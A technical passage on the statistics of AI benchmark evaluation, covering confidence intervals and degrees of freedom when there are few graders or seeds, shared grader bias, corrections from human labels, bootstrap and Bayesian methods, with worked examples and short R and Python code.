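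A better formula for $\nu$ cannot remove this problem without making some intervals wider. Pao-Lu Hsu showed in 1938 that a two-sample interval always has at least its nominal coverage if it uses the smaller sample's degrees of freedom. Wang and Liu prove that, within a broad class of methods, no shorter interval has this guarantee for every possible share. A method that adapts to the data can give shorter intervals for some shares only if it gives longer ones for others or loses the guarantee.

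To keep this guarantee with three graders, Hsu's interval always uses the multiplier 4.30. If the graders account for half of the variance, its coverage is above 99.9%, and it is nearly twice as wide as an interval that uses the multiplier for the true $\nu$ of 8.

### The advice that ν should exceed 4

Fisher and Tipton (2015), in a paper on *robumeta*, software for combining the results of many studies (meta-analysis), report that the Satterthwaite approximation was valid in simulations when the degrees of freedom exceeded 4. The variance estimate is still rough at $\nu = 4$, since its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/\nu}$, or 71%, of its expected value.

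A benchmark score can have a true $\nu$ of 4 in several ways. Coverage is 92.9% when two graders contribute half of the variance, about 93% when three contribute 71%, and 95% when five contribute all of it. The rule therefore keeps coverage within about two points of the target, as long as the evaluator applies it to the true $\nu$.

In practice the evaluator has only an estimate, which weakens the rule. In a benchmark evaluation, $\nu$ is calculated from the observed mean squares, so it rises when the graders happen to agree. The degrees of freedom in Fisher and Tipton's software depend mainly on the number of studies, their weights and an assumed pattern of dependence between results, so chance agreement between studies doesn't by itself raise them.

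In the example where three graders supply three quarters of the variance, the true $\nu$ is 3.6, below the threshold of 4, but the estimated $\nu$ exceeds 4 in 55% of evaluations. These tend to be evaluations where the graders happened to agree, and only 87% of their intervals contain the true score. An evaluator who reports the interval only when the estimated $\nu$ exceeds 4 therefore reports intervals that contain the true score less often than those of an evaluator who always reports them. A safer check is to calculate $\nu$ from the variances in earlier evaluations with more graders.

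### Evidence from radiology

Reader studies in radiology have long used a design much like a benchmark with a few graders. A handful of radiologists interpret the same scans from many patients, and the researchers want to know how accurate radiologists in general would be on patients in general. The radiologists correspond to graders and the patients to prompts.

A standard analysis, which Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995, starts with one accuracy estimate per reader. Because the readers see the same patients, their estimates rise and fall together when the sample of patients is easy or hard. Let $S^2$ be the variance of the $r$ readers' estimates, and let $C$ be the covariance between two readers' estimates that comes from sharing the patients. The variance of the average accuracy is then

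$$\hat V=\frac{S^2}{r}+C.$$

The first term rests on a few readers and the second on many patients. When the method compares two imaging techniques, its original version uses $r-1$ degrees of freedom, however much of the variance comes from the patients. This resembles Hsu's cautious rule. In 2007 Hillis proposed a replacement, which for a single average accuracy takes the form

$$\nu=\frac{(S^2/r+C)^2}{(S^2/r)^2/(r-1)}.$$

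This is the Satterthwaite formula with the patient term treated as known. It matches the shortcut for benchmarks where one part of the variance is estimated well and the other only roughly. In a table of marks with $n$ prompts and $g$ graders, $S^2/r$ corresponds to $MS_g/(ng)$ and $C$ to $(MS_p-MS_{pg})/(ng)$.

When five readers account for half of the variance, the true $\nu$ is 16, whereas a fixed $r-1$ rule gives 4. Using 16 lowers the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.78 to 2.12. For normally distributed effects, coverage is 98.9% with a fixed 4 degrees of freedom and 94.7% with Hillis's formula, even though the formula has to estimate $\nu$. A study with five radiologists can therefore use the shorter interval and keep coverage close to 95%. In an AI evaluation with two graders who account for half of the variance, coverage would be 92.9%, and it would fall to 89.7% if they accounted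 for three quarters.

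## When the Satterthwaite interval itself goes wrong

The coverage figures for the Satterthwaite interval assume normally distributed effects, independent graders and a complete table of marks. When an evaluation breaks one of these assumptions, the interval can be far too narrow or far too wide. Some failures show up in the output, for example as a negative variance estimate or less than one degree of freedom, but the most serious one, a bias that all the graders share, does not.

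### Subtracting mean squares

Suppose three graders mark the answers to 10 prompts in a pilot evaluation. The mean squares are 0.12 for prompts, 0.03 for graders and 0.10 for their interaction. The estimated variance of the score is $(0.12+0.03-0.10)/30$, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points, and

$$\nu=\frac{0.05^2}{0.12^2/9+0.03^2/2+0.10^2/18}=0.96.$$

With 0.96 degrees of freedom, the 95% t multiplier is higher than the 12.71 for one degree of freedom, so the interval extends more than 50 points on either side of the score. The sum without subtractions gives 11 degrees of freedom and an interval of plus or minus 16 points.

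Subtracting mean squares lowers the variance estimate but not its random error, so $\nu$ becomes very small when the subtracted terms nearly cancel the others. If the subtracted terms exceed the others, the variance estimate is negative and no interval can be computed. When all the weights are positive, $\nu$ cannot fall below the smallest degrees of freedom of any mean square, so a lower value is a clear sign of this problem.

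Satterthwaite only warned against negative weights. Gaylor and Hopper, in *Estimating the Degrees of Freedom for Linear Combinations of Mean Squares by Satterthwaite's Formula* (1969), used simulations to find when subtraction is harmless. Roughly, their rule accepts a difference of two mean squares if the first is enough larger than the second that the difference would be negative in at most about 2.5% of repetitions. The first mean square should also have at most 100 degrees of freedom, and at most twice as many as the second.

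The rule can also be applied to the ratio of the sum of the added mean squares to the sum of the subtracted ones. In the worked example with 200 prompts, three seeds and three graders, these sums are 1.64 and 0.27, so the ratio is about 6. A ratio of about 3 is enough for the degrees of freedom in that example. The pilot evaluation also needs a ratio of about 3, but its ratio is only 1.5.

The prompt terms rarely cause trouble in large benchmarks, because hundreds of prompts make $MS_p-MS_{pg}$ precise. The interaction of seeds and graders is riskier because, with three of each, $MS_{sg}$ has only 4 degrees of freedom. In that design, $MS_s+MS_g-MS_{sg}$ is negative in 26% of evaluations if neither seeds nor graders have effects of their own. The prompt terms usually keep the total positive, so the output looks normal, but the combined standard error may be smaller than the standard error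 from the prompt averages alone. An evaluator who sees this should use the sum without subtractions.

### When the software estimates a variance of zero

A mixed model normally sets a variance component to zero when its estimate would otherwise be negative. In the earlier example, with three training seeds and 500 pass-or-fail prompts, the prompts, seeds and their interaction contribute 2.00, 0.33 and 0.67 squared points to the variance. The model estimates the seed component as zero whenever $MS_s$ is smaller than $MS_{ps}$, which happens in 49% of evaluations if those contributions are the true ones.

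The software then calculates the interval as if seeds made no difference. The variance becomes 2.67 squared points with 499 degrees of freedom, and the interval is plus or minus 3.2 points. Coverage in those evaluations is still about 94%, because seeds contribute little to the variance. If they contributed 2.00 squared points, or 43% of the variance, the estimated seed variance would still be zero in 22% of evaluations, and coverage in those would be only 86%.

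In the example, $\nu$ jumps from about 29 to 499 when $MS_s$ drops from just above $MS_{ps}$ to just below it. If the prompts had almost no effect of their own, $\nu$ would jump from about 2 to several hundred, and the multiplier would fall from 4.30 to 1.96. Besides the warning about a singular fit, a $\nu$ close to the number of prompts or rows is a sign of this problem in an evaluation with only a few seeds or graders.

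Karl, Rushing and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees-of-Freedom Approximations for Conditional-Mean Inference in Random-Lot Stability Analysis*, studied the same boundary in drug testing, where manufacturers measure several production lots over time to set a drug's shelf life. In simulations with ten lots, where differences between lots made up 10% of the variance of a measurement, the software estimated no difference between the lots' average levels in 25% of data sets.

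They also found the opposite failure when the estimated variance was just above zero. In one example with 14 lots, the estimated lot variance was 1.9% of the total. The Satterthwaite method gave one degree of freedom for the mean of one particular lot, so the one-sided 95% multiplier was 6.31. For the mean across lots in general, the same model gave 13.2 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 1.77.

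The prediction for a particular lot combines that lot's own data with the overall average, and the estimated lot variance determines how much weight each gets. When the lot variance is near zero, a small change in it has a large effect on the prediction's variance, almost ten times its effect on the variance of the general mean. Uncertainty about the lot variance therefore makes the prediction's variance very uncertain, and $\nu$ drops sharply.

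A benchmark score corresponds to the general mean, so this collapse does not affect it. The collapse could occur when an evaluator uses a mixed model to estimate the score from one named grader or one training run.

For particular lots, Karl and colleagues recommend the containment method, which takes the degrees of freedom from the design instead of the estimated variances. In their main simulations, its coverage was between 94.6% and 95.7%. The method does not carry over to a benchmark score, because in the example with 14 lots it gives 111 degrees of freedom even for the general mean, which repeats the mistake of counting rows.

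Their fallback is to drop a random effect if it contributes less than 10% of the variance. A cutoff of 20% lowered coverage to as little as 92.7%. Even the 10% rule is risky with three graders, because if graders truly account for half of the variance of a score, their estimated share is still below 10% in about one evaluation in ten. It is safer to keep a term for every source that the claim treats as random, and to use the sum without subtractions if the estimate is zero.

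### Adding a source of error can shorten the interval

In the running example, the three graders contribute a standard error of 1.5 points. If they were the only source of variance, there would be 2 degrees of freedom and the interval would be plus or minus 6.5 points. Adding the prompts' standard error of 2.0 points narrows the interval to plus or minus 5.3 points.

| Standard error from prompts | Combined standard error | $\nu$ | Half-width |
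|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 8 | 4.9 |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 15 | 5.3 |
| 3.0 | 3.4 | 50 | 6.7 |

M. Ballico, who worked in metrology, the science of measurement, published this objection to the formula in 2000. In *Anomalous Behaviour of the Welch-Satterthwaite Approximation* (2022), O'Hagan, Cox and Wright consider it serious for metrology, where small samples are common. They prove that the anomaly can arise whenever one sample has fewer than seven observations.

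The shortcut formula for one rough and one well-estimated part shows where the seven comes from. Suppose the rough part is the only source of variance, and the evaluator adds a well-estimated part 1% as large. The standard error rises by 0.5% and $\nu$ rises by 2%. The interval gets shorter if the 2% rise in $\nu$ lowers the multiplier by more than 0.5%. For 95% intervals, this happens with up to 5 degrees of freedom, which means up to six graders or seeds.

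Metrologists published two replies in 2001. Hall and Willink defended the formula with a study of its coverage. Lee (2001), in *Should (T1 − T2) Have Larger Uncertainty Than T1?*, had encountered the same puzzle when comparing temperature standards between laboratories, where the interval for the difference between two laboratories was sometimes narrower than the interval for one of them. Lee explains that all these intervals can still achieve their stated confidence level.

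The replies are right about coverage. A well-estimated prompt variance limits how small the standard error can get when three graders agree by chance, so a smaller multiplier is enough. Wang and Liu's more recent simulations support this for moderately small samples. The lowest coverage of the Satterthwaite interval was 94.4% with samples of 5 and 15, and 94.8% with samples of 8 and 20.

The objection still matters for reading the intervals, because with few degrees of freedom a wider interval does not necessarily mean that the score varies more. An evaluator who wants to know which source causes the most uncertainty should compare standard errors. Evaluators should also decide which sources are random before seeing the widths, to avoid treating the prompts as random just because that gives the shorter interval.

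### Pass-or-fail scores near 0% or 100%

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and an evaluator tests it on 500 of them. With hundreds of degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 1.96 and nothing in the output looks wrong, but the usual 95% interval contains the true refusal rate only 87% of the time.

Student's t distribution requires the score and its standard error to be independent, but for pass-or-fail marks the score determines the standard error. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests. In an evaluation of 500 requests it will fail on five on average, but in 12% of such evaluations it will fail on two or fewer. The score is then so high, and the standard error so small, that the whole 95% interval lies above the true score. With 100 requests, there is a 37% chance of no failures, which gives a standard error of zero.

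Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the usual interval on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred prompts. When the score is near 0% or 100%, however, the number of rare outcomes matters more than the number of prompts. An evaluator should be suspicious of the interval when there are fewer than about ten failures or ten passes, or when it extends below 0% or above 100%.

If prompts are the only source of variance, Wilson's interval for a proportion solves most of the problem. It includes every candidate true score that is consistent with the observed score, with the standard error calculated from the candidate score. In the example with 500 requests, its coverage is 96%.

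Graders cause a similar problem. When almost every answer passes, a lenient grader cannot raise the score much, but an unusually strict one can lower it a lot, so the grader effects are skewed. If they follow an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, and account for all the variance, Student's interval from three graders has about 88% coverage instead of 95%.

An average score near 50% can come from individual prompts with scores near 0% or 100%. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, points out that models solve many benchmark problems nearly always or nearly never. In the extreme case where a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, every run gives exactly 50%, although a new set of problems could give a different score.

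An interval that pools all the answers as independent passes and failures is wrong for both kinds of claim. Ye cites a study of repeated coding evaluations in which the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. Using the prompt averages avoids making the interval too narrow for new problems, as in the earlier formula for generations.

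### Logistic models can err on the wide side

Satterthwaite degrees of freedom may not work for pass-or-fail marks even after switching to a logistic mixed model. Li and Redden (2015), in *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model*, simulated medical trials that assign whole clinics or other clusters of patients to one of two treatments. Each trial had 10, 20 or 30 clusters averaging 20 to 100 patients each, and the outcome occurred in 25% of the control patients. A comparison of two training methods with five seeds each has the same structure as a 10-cluster trial, with each trained model as a cluster.

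With fewer than 30 clusters and no treatment effect, the Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger methods both produced false positives far less often than the intended 5% of the time. Both also had less power to detect real differences. The outcome rate was 25%, so extreme scores cannot explain the result.

The best method was Between-Within, which sets the degrees of freedom to the number of clusters minus two. It kept the false-positive rate near 5% even with 10 clusters. For two training methods with five seeds each, it would give 8 degrees of freedom. The containment and residual methods, which both base their degrees of freedom on the number of patients, produced too many false positives, which is further evidence against using containment for a benchmark score.

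### Missing and unequal marks

A model grader may refuse to mark some answers or return text that the evaluator's program cannot read, which leaves gaps in the table of scores. The formulas for a complete table then don't apply, because some of their mean squares don't follow scaled chi-square distributions and are no longer independent.

Suppose 500 pass-or-fail prompts have a score of 72%, and each of three equally strict graders leaves a random fifth of the prompts ungraded. The graders then mark different mixtures of easy and hard prompts. This alone gives their averages a standard deviation of about 1.0 point and adds a false 0.6 points to the grader standard error. The same differences in difficulty also affect the mean square for prompts, so the grader and prompt mean squares share some random error.

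Willink and Hall extend the Satterthwaite formula to a common form of dependence between errors, a case that the international measurement guide does not cover. In some nested designs, the effects of the dependence and the departure from chi-square partly cancel, but an evaluator cannot count on this.

Keeping only the prompts that all three graders marked restores a complete table but discards data. If each grader independently misses a fifth of the prompts, only 51% remain, and the standard error due to prompts rises from 2.0 to 2.8 points. Rerunning the model graders on the prompts they missed is usually better. A mixed model can handle the remaining gaps, though unequal group sizes also affect its degrees of freedom. In Li and Redden's simulations, the Satterthwaite method became even more cautious as cluster sizes varied more, but this variation had little effect once there were 30 clusters.

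A mixed model does not help if the missing marks depend on the quality of the answers in a way that the other marks don't show. For example, a grader might refuse to read the most harmful answers, so the remaining marks make the AI model look safer than it is. The evaluator should compare the other graders' marks on answers with and without missing marks, and have a person mark a sample of the refused answers.

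### Graders that share a bias

Grader models from the same developer, or trained on similar data, may make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes produce no disagreement between graders, so the estimated grader variance does not include them.

Suppose each grader's error has one part shared by all the graders and another part of its own. If the variance of a single grader's error is $\sigma^2$ and the shared part supplies a fraction $r$ of it, the average of $g$ graders has an error variance of

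$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{g}\right).$$

The spread between the graders captures only $\sigma^2(1-r)/g$. With three graders and $r$ equal to one half, this is a quarter of the true variance, so the standard error is half as large as it should be.

| Graders, with half of the error variance shared | True variance relative to the estimate | Coverage of Student's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 times | 84% |
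| 5 | 6 times | 68% |
| 10 | 11 times | 49% |

These figures apply when graders are the only source of variance. Adding graders makes the interval less reliable because it reduces the error that shows up as disagreement between graders but not the error they share. Each added grader also raises the degrees of freedom, which lowers the t multiplier and narrows the interval further. The shortfall affects claims about how human experts would judge the answers, but not claims about the average mark that models like these graders would give.

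Ian Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* shows that a panel of models can easily mislead. Six models from six providers scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The average of their scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with two human raters on a random sample. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and researchers commonly call 0.66 "substantial".

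The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), while the human scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The models rated one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low on a five-point scale. Averaging the scores of models from different providers did not remove this bias.

Higher agreement with humans does not necessarily reduce the risk. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the false-positive rate was highest when several common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to the intended 5% only when they were above 0.99. This is probably because even a small systematic bias becomes statistically detectable when a grader has little random error. For pass-or-fail marks, higher agreement did lower the false-positive rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

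### Correcting the score with human labels

A shared bias only becomes visible when the evaluator compares the model graders with an outside standard. Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, does this with prediction-powered inference, a method that combines model marks on every answer with human marks on a random subset. If $m_i$ is the model mark on answer $i$ and $h_i$ the human mark, the corrected score is

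$$\frac{w}{N}\sum_{\text{all}}m_i+\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{\text{labeled}}(h_i-w\,m_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $n_h$ the number with human marks, and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the model marks predict the human ones. With $w=1$, this is the average model mark plus the average human correction. If the models are 5 points too lenient throughout, the correction takes off those 5 points.

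The interval includes the uncertainty of the correction, so it depends heavily on the number of human marks. They are worth approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n_h}{1-\rho^2(1-n_h/N)}$$

human marks without the help of a model, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and model marks. For a score of 72% on 500 prompts with 50 human marks and $\rho^2=0.6$, this gives 109. The standard error is 4.3 points and the interval about plus or minus 8.6. That is much wider than the ±5.3 from the running example, but it covers the score that the human raters would have given. The 50 human marks alone would give an interval of plus or minus 13 points.

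In the essay study, 30 human marks per topic were enough to remove the false finding, with a corrected p-value of 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of essays, the corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of them. The correction can also reveal a real effect that a bias has hidden. In a constructed example, new instructions improved a system's writing by 1.5 points out of 25, but a grader that favored long answers measured a difference of −0.08. Correcting this with 15 human marks for each version gave an estimate of 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

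The human marks must come from a random sample, and the evaluator must not have tuned the grader's instructions on the same answers. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human marks for each system under comparison, and evalstats does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15. If $\rho^2$ is below about 0.2, the model marks are not worth using.

The correction has a similar zero-variance problem. If the human and model marks agree on every labeled answer, it treats the grader as perfect, no matter how small the sample is. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial answers for each system, one that the model marks slightly too high and one that it marks slightly too low.

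Human raters can also share a bias or be strict. If the same two people provide all the human marks, an interval meant to apply to human raters in general needs a rater variance term, which has only one degree of freedom.

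## What to use when there are only two to five seeds or graders

With only two or three seeds or graders, the Satterthwaite interval can be too narrow when their scores happen to agree. The alternatives either widen the interval enough to allow for this or use outside information. Their widths can be compared with the Satterthwaite interval of plus or minus 5.3 points in the running example, where a score of 72% has standard errors of 2.0 points from 500 prompts and 1.5 points from three graders.

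### Using the smallest degrees of freedom

The simplest safe method, an extension of Hsu's two-sample rule, is to multiply the combined standard error by the t multiplier for the source with the fewest degrees of freedom. In the running example, this gives plus or minus 10.8 points.

Hsu's method assumes normally distributed effects and a variance estimate that involves no subtraction, such as the sum of the squared standard errors for prompts, seeds and graders. In Wang and Liu's simulations with samples of 3 and 30, Hsu's interval kept its 95% coverage, while the Satterthwaite interval's coverage fell to 92.3%. However, Hsu's interval is wider, and with two graders its multiplier is 12.71, which usually makes it too wide to be useful.

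### A separate multiplier for each source

A narrower interval has the same guarantee. The evaluator multiplies each source's standard error by its own Student multiplier before combining them:

$$\text{half-width}=\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2\,\mathrm{SE}_i^2}.$$

In the running example, this method gives $\sqrt{(1.96\times 2.0)^2+(4.30\times 1.5)^2}$, or plus or minus 7.6 points. The large multiplier, 4.30, now applies only to the graders. In the worked example with 200 prompts, three seeds and three graders, the method gives plus or minus 10.2 points, compared with 12.9 using the smallest degrees of freedom and 6.3 using Satterthwaite.

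The proof is short. Let $w_i$ be the true share of the variance from source $i$, and let $X_i$ be its estimated variance divided by its true variance. The interval contains the true score whenever $Z^2\le\sum w_i t_i^2X_i$, where $Z$ is standard normal. Let $G(v)$ be the probability that $Z^2$ is at most $v$. This function is concave, so

$$E\left[G\left(\sum w_i t_i^2 X_i\right)\right]\ \ge\ \sum w_i\,E\left[G(t_i^2X_i)\right]=\sum w_i\times 0.95=0.95.$$

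Each term on the right is the coverage of an ordinary Student interval, which is exactly 95%. The argument works for any number of sources of variance. With three graders and many prompts, coverage is between 95% and 98%, whatever the graders' share of the variance.

Wang and Liu prove that Hsu's interval is the shortest with a coverage guarantee, but only among intervals with a fixed multiplier. They conjecture that no method without a prior can keep the guarantee and sometimes be shorter than Hsu's interval without ever being longer. The interval with separate multipliers is a counterexample whenever the sources have different degrees of freedom. It avoids their trade-off between widths because its overall multiplier varies, rising towards 4.30 as the graders' share of the estimated variance approaches 100%.

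### Kenward–Roger

The Kenward–Roger method corrects both the standard error and the degrees of freedom of a mixed model. The usual standard error treats the estimated variance components as the true values. When marks are missing, the model uses those estimates to weight the data, so errors in the estimates add uncertainty that the usual formula leaves out. *Generalised Linear Mixed Model Specification, Analysis, Fitting, and Optimal Design in R* (2023) reports that this omission makes intervals too narrow when there are few clusters, and that the Kenward–Roger correction can overcorrect in very small samples.

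For a complete table of marks, the Kenward–Roger correction to the standard error is zero, because the score is a plain average that doesn't depend on the estimated variance components. *A studentized permutation test for the treatment effect in individual participant data* cites proofs that Kenward–Roger and Satterthwaite give the same degrees of freedom for a single effect. Kenward–Roger therefore doesn't correct for three graders agreeing by chance.

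*Missing continuous outcomes under covariate dependent missingness in cluster randomised trials* (2016) reports that, with few clusters, tests based on the normal distribution gave too many false positives. Tests based on Student's t stayed close to the intended rate with Satterthwaite, Kenward–Roger or a third choice of degrees of freedom. The paper does not show the figures, but its result suggests that replacing 1.96 with a value from the t distribution matters more than choosing between Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger. Kenward–Roger is worth using when marks are missing, and its main drawback is the extra computing time.

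### Parametric bootstrap

A parametric bootstrap replaces the t table with simulation. The evaluator fits a mixed model, uses it to generate a new table of marks with new prompts, seeds and graders, and refits the model to that table. Each repetition gives a simulated score and a simulated standard error. The quantity to keep is their t ratio:

$$t^*=\frac{\text{simulated score}-\text{original score}}{\text{simulated standard error}}.$$

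The 95th percentile of $|t^*|$ becomes the multiplier for the original standard error. With the model `fit` from the worked calculation, the R code is:

```r
stat <- function(m) c(fixef(m), sqrt(vcov(m)[1, 1]))
b <- bootMer(fit, stat, nsim = 2000)
t_ratio <- (b$t[, 1] - fixef(fit)) / b$t[, 2]
multiplier <- quantile(abs(t_ratio), 0.95, na.rm = TRUE)
```

Each simulation needs to produce a standard error as well as a score. For a complete table, the simulated scores follow a normal distribution around the original score, with the estimated standard error as their standard deviation, so their middle 95% is the same as the normal interval. The built-in command `confint(fit, method = "boot")` has this problem because by default it takes percentiles of the simulated estimates. The t ratio avoids it because the standard error also varies between simulations.

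In the running example, the bootstrap multiplier is 2.08, compared with 2.13 from the Satterthwaite formula, so the interval is plus or minus 5.2 points. This multiplier is right for the estimated variances, but those estimates may be wrong. If the three real graders happened to agree, the simulated graders will agree too. When three graders account for three quarters of the variance, coverage is about 92%, which is below the 95% target and slightly below Satterthwaite's 93%. The bootstrap's advantage is that it also works for incomplete tables and for models with no simple formula for the degrees of freedom.

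### Generalized intervals

Generalized intervals, also called fiducial intervals, allow for a true grader variance much larger than the estimate. For each source with mean square $MS_i$ and $\nu_i$ degrees of freedom, the evaluator draws $Q_i$ from a chi-square distribution with $\nu_i$ degrees of freedom and treats $\nu_iMS_i/Q_i$ as a possible value of the expected mean square. A small $Q_i$ gives a large value, which corresponds to the case where the sampled prompts, seeds or graders happened to agree closely. The evaluator combines these values into a variance for the score, draws a normal error with that variance and repeats the process many times.

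If the variance estimate has no subtractions, this is equivalent to adding an independent Student t error for each source. In Python:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng()
parts = [(2.0, 499), (1.5, 2)]     # standard error, degrees of freedom
draws = 72 + sum(se * rng.standard_t(df, 1_000_000) for se, df in parts)
np.quantile(draws, [0.025, 0.975])
```

The result is plus or minus 7.4 points, close to the 7.6 from separate multipliers. If the variance estimate includes subtractions, some draws will be negative and the evaluator has to set them to zero, so the simpler sum is preferable.

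Wang and Liu report that this type of interval had at least 97.5% coverage in two-sample simulations and was 18 to 45% longer than Hsu's when the smaller sample supplied nearly all the variance. These length figures overstate its width because the simulation used the 97.5th percentile of an absolute value, which gives a 97.5% interval instead of a 95% one. With a sample of three, the 97.5% multiplier is 6.21 and the 95% multiplier is 4.30, which accounts for the reported excess of 44%. With the correct percentile, the two intervals coincide when the smaller sample dominates the variance. For three graders who supply three quarters of the variance, the 95% version has about 97% coverage.

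Evaluators can also use chi-square draws to quickly check any of these methods on a planned design. *Confidence intervals for linear combinations of variances* (2016), a blog post with R code, used them to test intervals for a sum of variances. Coverage was within one percentage point of the target with 10 or 15 levels per source. With three levels, both ends of the interval tended to be too high. Those intervals were for a variance, not a score, but an evaluator can simulate mean squares in the same way and count how often an interval for the score contains the true score.

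### Bayesian models and the prior on grader variance

A Bayesian hierarchical model starts with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, including the standard deviation between graders, and updates it with the data. The 95% interval is the range that contains 95% of the resulting probability for the true score. The prior on grader variance can determine the width of this interval when there are only three graders, while the prior on prompt variance hardly matters when there are hundreds of prompts.

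In the running example, the three graders' average marks have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The intervals below use the same data but different priors on the true standard deviation between graders. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, and its scale is the standard deviation of the full normal distribution.

| Prior on the standard deviation between graders | Half-width (points) |
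|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 2.5 points | 5.2 |
| Half-normal, scale 5 points | 6.3 |
| Half-normal, scale 10 points | 8.0 |
| Flat on the logarithm | 7.4 |
| Flat on the standard deviation itself | 27 |

One flat prior gives an interval almost four times as wide as the other, although both sound neutral. The prior that is flat on the logarithm of the standard deviation gives the generalized interval. Wang and Liu describe this equivalence for two samples. This prior works here because the example has no interaction. In a full mixed model, it puts unlimited weight on a grader variance near zero and does not give a valid result. The prior that is flat on the standard deviation itself fails with two graders because it leaves too much probability on arbitrarily large values.

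Standard software priors need checking too. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations of model predictions, used a half-t prior with 3 degrees of freedom and scale 2.5 for differences between test cases in a logistic model. For three graders, the same prior would be far from neutral, because it gives a 50% chance that the standard deviation between graders exceeds 1.9 on the log-odds scale. With a standard deviation of 1.9, a grader one standard deviation stricter than average would lower a pass rate of 72% to 28%.

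The best source for a prior is earlier evaluations. If ten graders in a previous evaluation had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, their 9 degrees of freedom add to the current 2, and the interval becomes plus or minus 5.1 points. Such a prior also keeps the interval from narrowing too much when the current graders agree by chance. If they had contributed a standard error of only 0.5 points, the Satterthwaite interval would shrink to plus or minus 4.1 points, but the Bayesian interval only to 4.9. Using this prior assumes that the earlier graders and task are comparable to the current ones, and three new graders are too few to test that assumption well.

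A prior can also keep the estimated grader variance away from zero, which is why Messing suggests half-t priors for models with a singular fit.

### Logistic mixed models for pass-or-fail marks

For pass-or-fail marks, NIST's report AI 800-3 (2026) recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. These describe the probability of a pass on a scale that cannot go below 0% or above 100%. In the simplest version,

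$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m+b_i,$$

where $p_{mi}$ is the probability that model $m$ passes prompt $i$, $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the prompt is. The $b_i$ follow a normal distribution, so the model can describe new prompts from the same population.

To convert the ability $\theta_m$ into a benchmark score, the evaluator must average the predicted probability of passing over the distribution of prompts. If $\theta_m$ is 1.5, the AI model passes a prompt of average difficulty 82% of the time, but if the $b_i$ have a standard deviation of 2, its average over all prompts is only 71%.

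NIST tested the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary, the ordinary average with its usual standard error already gave valid intervals for performance on similar new questions. Running more trials per question narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further while giving similar scores. The mixed model's extra precision depends on additional assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed, though the fitted model provides some ways to check them.

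The statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency in answers to the same question. The tested language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging logical arguments. Results varied more between questions on the table task. Answers to the same question were less consistent on the logic task, so more generations per prompt would help more there.

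None of this solves the problem of having few graders. NIST's variance decomposition covers questions and repeated answers, not graders. An evaluator can add a grader term, but software will usually still multiply the standard error by 1.96, which makes the interval too narrow when there are few graders. A parametric bootstrap or an informative prior has to widen it. The evaluator should also avoid judging how much graders matter from variance shares on the log-odds scale. In the April 2026 version of Messing's paper, disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 44% of the variance of safety marks on the ordinary scale but 87% on the log-odds scale. The shares differ because most answers were safe, and small differences in probability near 100% become large differences in log-odds.

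In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek use a Bayesian relative of this model, with an extra parameter for results that vary more between runs than independent passes and failures would. The extended model fitted the data much better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of AI agents. The rankings barely changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. Ordinary pass-or-fail models can therefore understate the variation between runs, even before graders add any.

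### Why resampling three graders fails

The ordinary bootstrap draws new samples from the observed data instead of a fitted model. Evaluators often resample only the prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tests how well a model grader picks the best of four answers. It resamples whole prompts with replacement 5,000 times and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. Keeping the four answers to a prompt together preserves their dependence. Every resample uses the same graders, so the interval applies only to them. Messing recommends this method when the claim is about a fixed panel.

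Resampling graders as well might seem to extend the claim to graders in general. Suppose $g$ graders have average marks $y_1,\dots,y_g$, with mean $\bar y$ and sample variance $s^2$. The average of $g$ draws with replacement has variance

$$\frac{1}{g}\cdot\frac{1}{g}\sum_j(y_j-\bar y)^2=\frac{g-1}{g}\cdot\frac{s^2}{g}.$$

The correct estimate is $s^2/g$, so resampling understates the grader variance by a factor of $(g-1)/g$. This bias is negligible with 500 prompts but not with three graders. With so few graders, there are also very few distinct resamples, because only the number of times each grader appears matters.

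| Graders | Share of the grader variance that resampling captures | Distinct resamples | Coverage with 1.96 if graders supply all the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3 | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 10 | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 35 | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 126 | 85% |

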